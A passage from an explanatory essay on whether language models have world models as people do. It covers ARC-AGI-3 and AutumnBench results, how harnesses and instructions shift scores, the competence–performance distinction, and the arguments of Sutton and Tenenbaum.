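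In a separate test, ARC Prize let Astra write and run its own programs. For a maze with guards, Astra first wrote a program to find routes, then added one for combat and another for the guards' patrols. It also wrote one to compare its predictions with what happened. Neither Claude 4 Sonnet, when it misread the blue square, nor the human participants had such tools, so these results reflect the combined abilities of Astra and its software.

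Some of the improvement might come from practice. ARC Prize published sample games before and at the launch, and a company could generate many similar ones to train on. *ARC-AGI-3* gives a reason to suspect this kind of training: Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, when reasoning about earlier puzzles in the series, used their standard colour code although nobody had told it the code. To limit the problem, the designers made the test games different from the public ones and kept them private. This prevents a model from simply memorising a test game, but not from practising on games of the same type. The people tested had often had practice too, from years of playing video games.

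ARC Prize notes that the games, unlike most of life, have fixed rules and definite goals, and it doesn't claim that Astra has general intelligence. So Astra's result is strong evidence that a machine can build an accurate model of a small, unfamiliar world about as efficiently as people can, but much weaker evidence about worlds where the player gets no signal that a level is complete.

### What makes a comparison fair

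Results on both benchmarks depend heavily on the test conditions. In 2020, the psychologist Chaz Firestone applied the old linguistic distinction between competence and performance to comparisons of people and machines. A system's competence is what it is able to do, and its performance is what it does on a given occasion. A person who knows the way home can still miss a turning while on the phone. When a person and a machine perform differently, we can infer a difference in competence only if nothing else about the test explains the difference in performance.

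In an extreme case, Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% by itself on one variant of an ARC-AGI-3 game and 97.1% with a harness that researchers at Duke University had built. Opus could evidently perceive the grid and plan a move. But part of the 97.1% was due to the researchers' competence, since they had designed the harness with some of the games in mind. In another game, Opus scored 0.0% with or without the harness.

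Scores can also depend on how a test is presented. On AutumnBench, people got an interactive tutorial and a moving picture, while the models got written instructions and lists of colour names. People also had to keep up with a world that changed several times a second, whereas the models had no time limit. When Warrier and colleagues tried four versions of the instructions on a selection of tasks, Claude 4 Sonnet's average score ranged from 6% to 26%. Some of this may be noise, because scores vary so much from task to task. Still, a single score is a poor measure of ability, in a person or a model, if clearer instructions might quadruple it.

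Researchers also make allowances for people that they don't usually make for machines. ARC Prize excluded sessions in which participants hurried through the games without really trying. This is sensible if the aim is to measure competence, but then a machine should get the same allowance for its careless runs, such as several attempts at each task.

Another problem is that researchers can examine networks much more closely than people. They can read a network's internal activity, edit it, and restart the network repeatedly from exactly the same point. With people, they mostly have to rely on behaviour, and remembering earlier questions can affect a person's later answers. Closer examination can provide evidence for a world model, as when a probe found a representation of the board inside Othello-GPT that its moves alone wouldn't have proved. It can also count against a network. Suppose that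 a person and a network each contradict themselves on 1% of pairs of questions. A researcher who tests the network on 1,000 pairs will find about ten contradictions. If she tests the person on only five pairs, there is a 95% chance that she'll find none, in which case the person will look more coherent than the network.

A fair comparison would use the same number of behavioural tests for people and language models. We could still learn about a model from evidence inside its network, but that evidence couldn't show that people are any different.

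### Imitating people who have models

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning (training by reward), has a different reason for putting people and language models in separate categories. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that language models imitate people, who have models of the world, but that imitating someone with a model is not the same as having one. A language model learns to predict what a person would say, which Sutton thinks is different from predicting what will happen.

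This claim is about where a world model came from, which doesn't determine how accurate it is. The stranger who copies the bus company's timetable has never watched a bus, but his copy is as accurate as the original. Othello-GPT was trained only to continue lists of moves, and it learned to track the board. So a system that starts by imitating players can acquire a model of the board they were playing on.

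But Sutton's point does matter for accuracy where people are wrong. Suppose people generally say the weekday bus is on time with probability 0.9, when the truth is 0.8. A network that learns to predict what people say will approach 0.9 as it trains on more text. Its divergence from the truth will approach 0.044 nats, worse than model B's 0.026, and more text of the same kind won't reduce it. A network that predicted the buses themselves would approach 0.8. The example is artificial, because real text includes the bus company's records as well as passengers' complaints. A good enough network could learn both that the bus is on time 80% of the time and that people exaggerate.

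The objection is also about learning. A passenger who expects a bus and doesn't see one can correct her model, whereas a pure imitator gets no feedback on whether its predictions about the world came true. Sutton's argument on this point applies best to a language model that has had only its basic training. Later training, by reward, corrects the model using what happens in the world, or in a part of it that a computer can check. In ARC-AGI-3, Astra had to work out unfamiliar games by acting and seeing what happened. It may have imitated human methods of investigation, but it couldn't have copied the rules from anyone's description.

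Patel replied that the distinction is one of degree. That seems right about training, since a developer can mix imitation and reward in any proportion, and people also learn partly by imitation. A passenger, for example, learned most of what she knows about buses in other cities from other people. But this doesn't show that having a world model is also a matter of degree, because a gradual change in training can produce a sudden change in the network.

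### Growing up and scaling up

Tenenbaum agrees with Sutton that modelling the world comes before language, but he draws a different contrast between people and language models. He thinks that intelligence starts with the ability to represent a changing world and predict the effects of one's actions, and that brains have this ability from the beginning. Mice have no language and brains about a thousand times smaller than ours, yet they can find their way around new places and handle new objects. Children build models before they can talk, and language then makes those models far more powerful. Tenenbaum calls this "growing up". He contrasts it with "scaling up", in which developers start with a simple mechanism for predicting patterns and hope that world models will emerge from enough data.

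He thinks language models work better as one part of a larger system. In one project, he and three colleagues gave people written descriptions of red and yellow blocks stacked on a table, and asked whether mostly red or mostly yellow blocks would fall off if something bumped the table. A language model translated the same descriptions into a program that specified the scene, and a simulator calculated what would happen after the bump. The results predicted people's answers almost as well as earlier simulations had predicted answers about pictures.

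Like the block-tower experiment by Battaglia and colleagues, this comparison measures how closely a system's judgements match people's, not how often they are right. Tenenbaum reports that AI systems have yet to match people's judgements as closely as these simulations do. We can conclude that the systems don't reason about blocks as people do, but not that they are worse at predicting how blocks will behave.

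Tenenbaum's stronger claim is that people can learn a usable model of a new situation from very little experience. He suggests that they may assemble a small model for each problem from remembered pieces, including only what seems relevant, rather than carry around one enormous model of the world. He and his colleagues built a prototype that works this way and tested it on questions about canoe races. It estimates how strong each paddler is from who beat whom. When told that a paddler hardly slept the night before, it adds tiredness to its model, although nobody had included that factor. Its answers were closer to people's answers than those of a language model reasoning in words alone.

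If people work this way, it may be a mistake to ask how accurate a person's world model is, because she has parts and the ability to combine them rather than a complete model that could be scored. This would help explain why the same person can catch a ball well but draw its path badly, since she may build a different model for each task.

Tenenbaum concedes that in each domain where his group's models predict people well, scientists wrote at least part of the code. His argument is therefore better at describing what a good learner should do than at proving that language models can't do it. Astra's programs for the maze, which have separate parts for routes, combat and patrols, look rather like the small, purpose-built models he describes. Astra may have learned to build such models differently from any child, after reading far more than anyone could in a lifetime, but that doesn't settle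 whose models are better.
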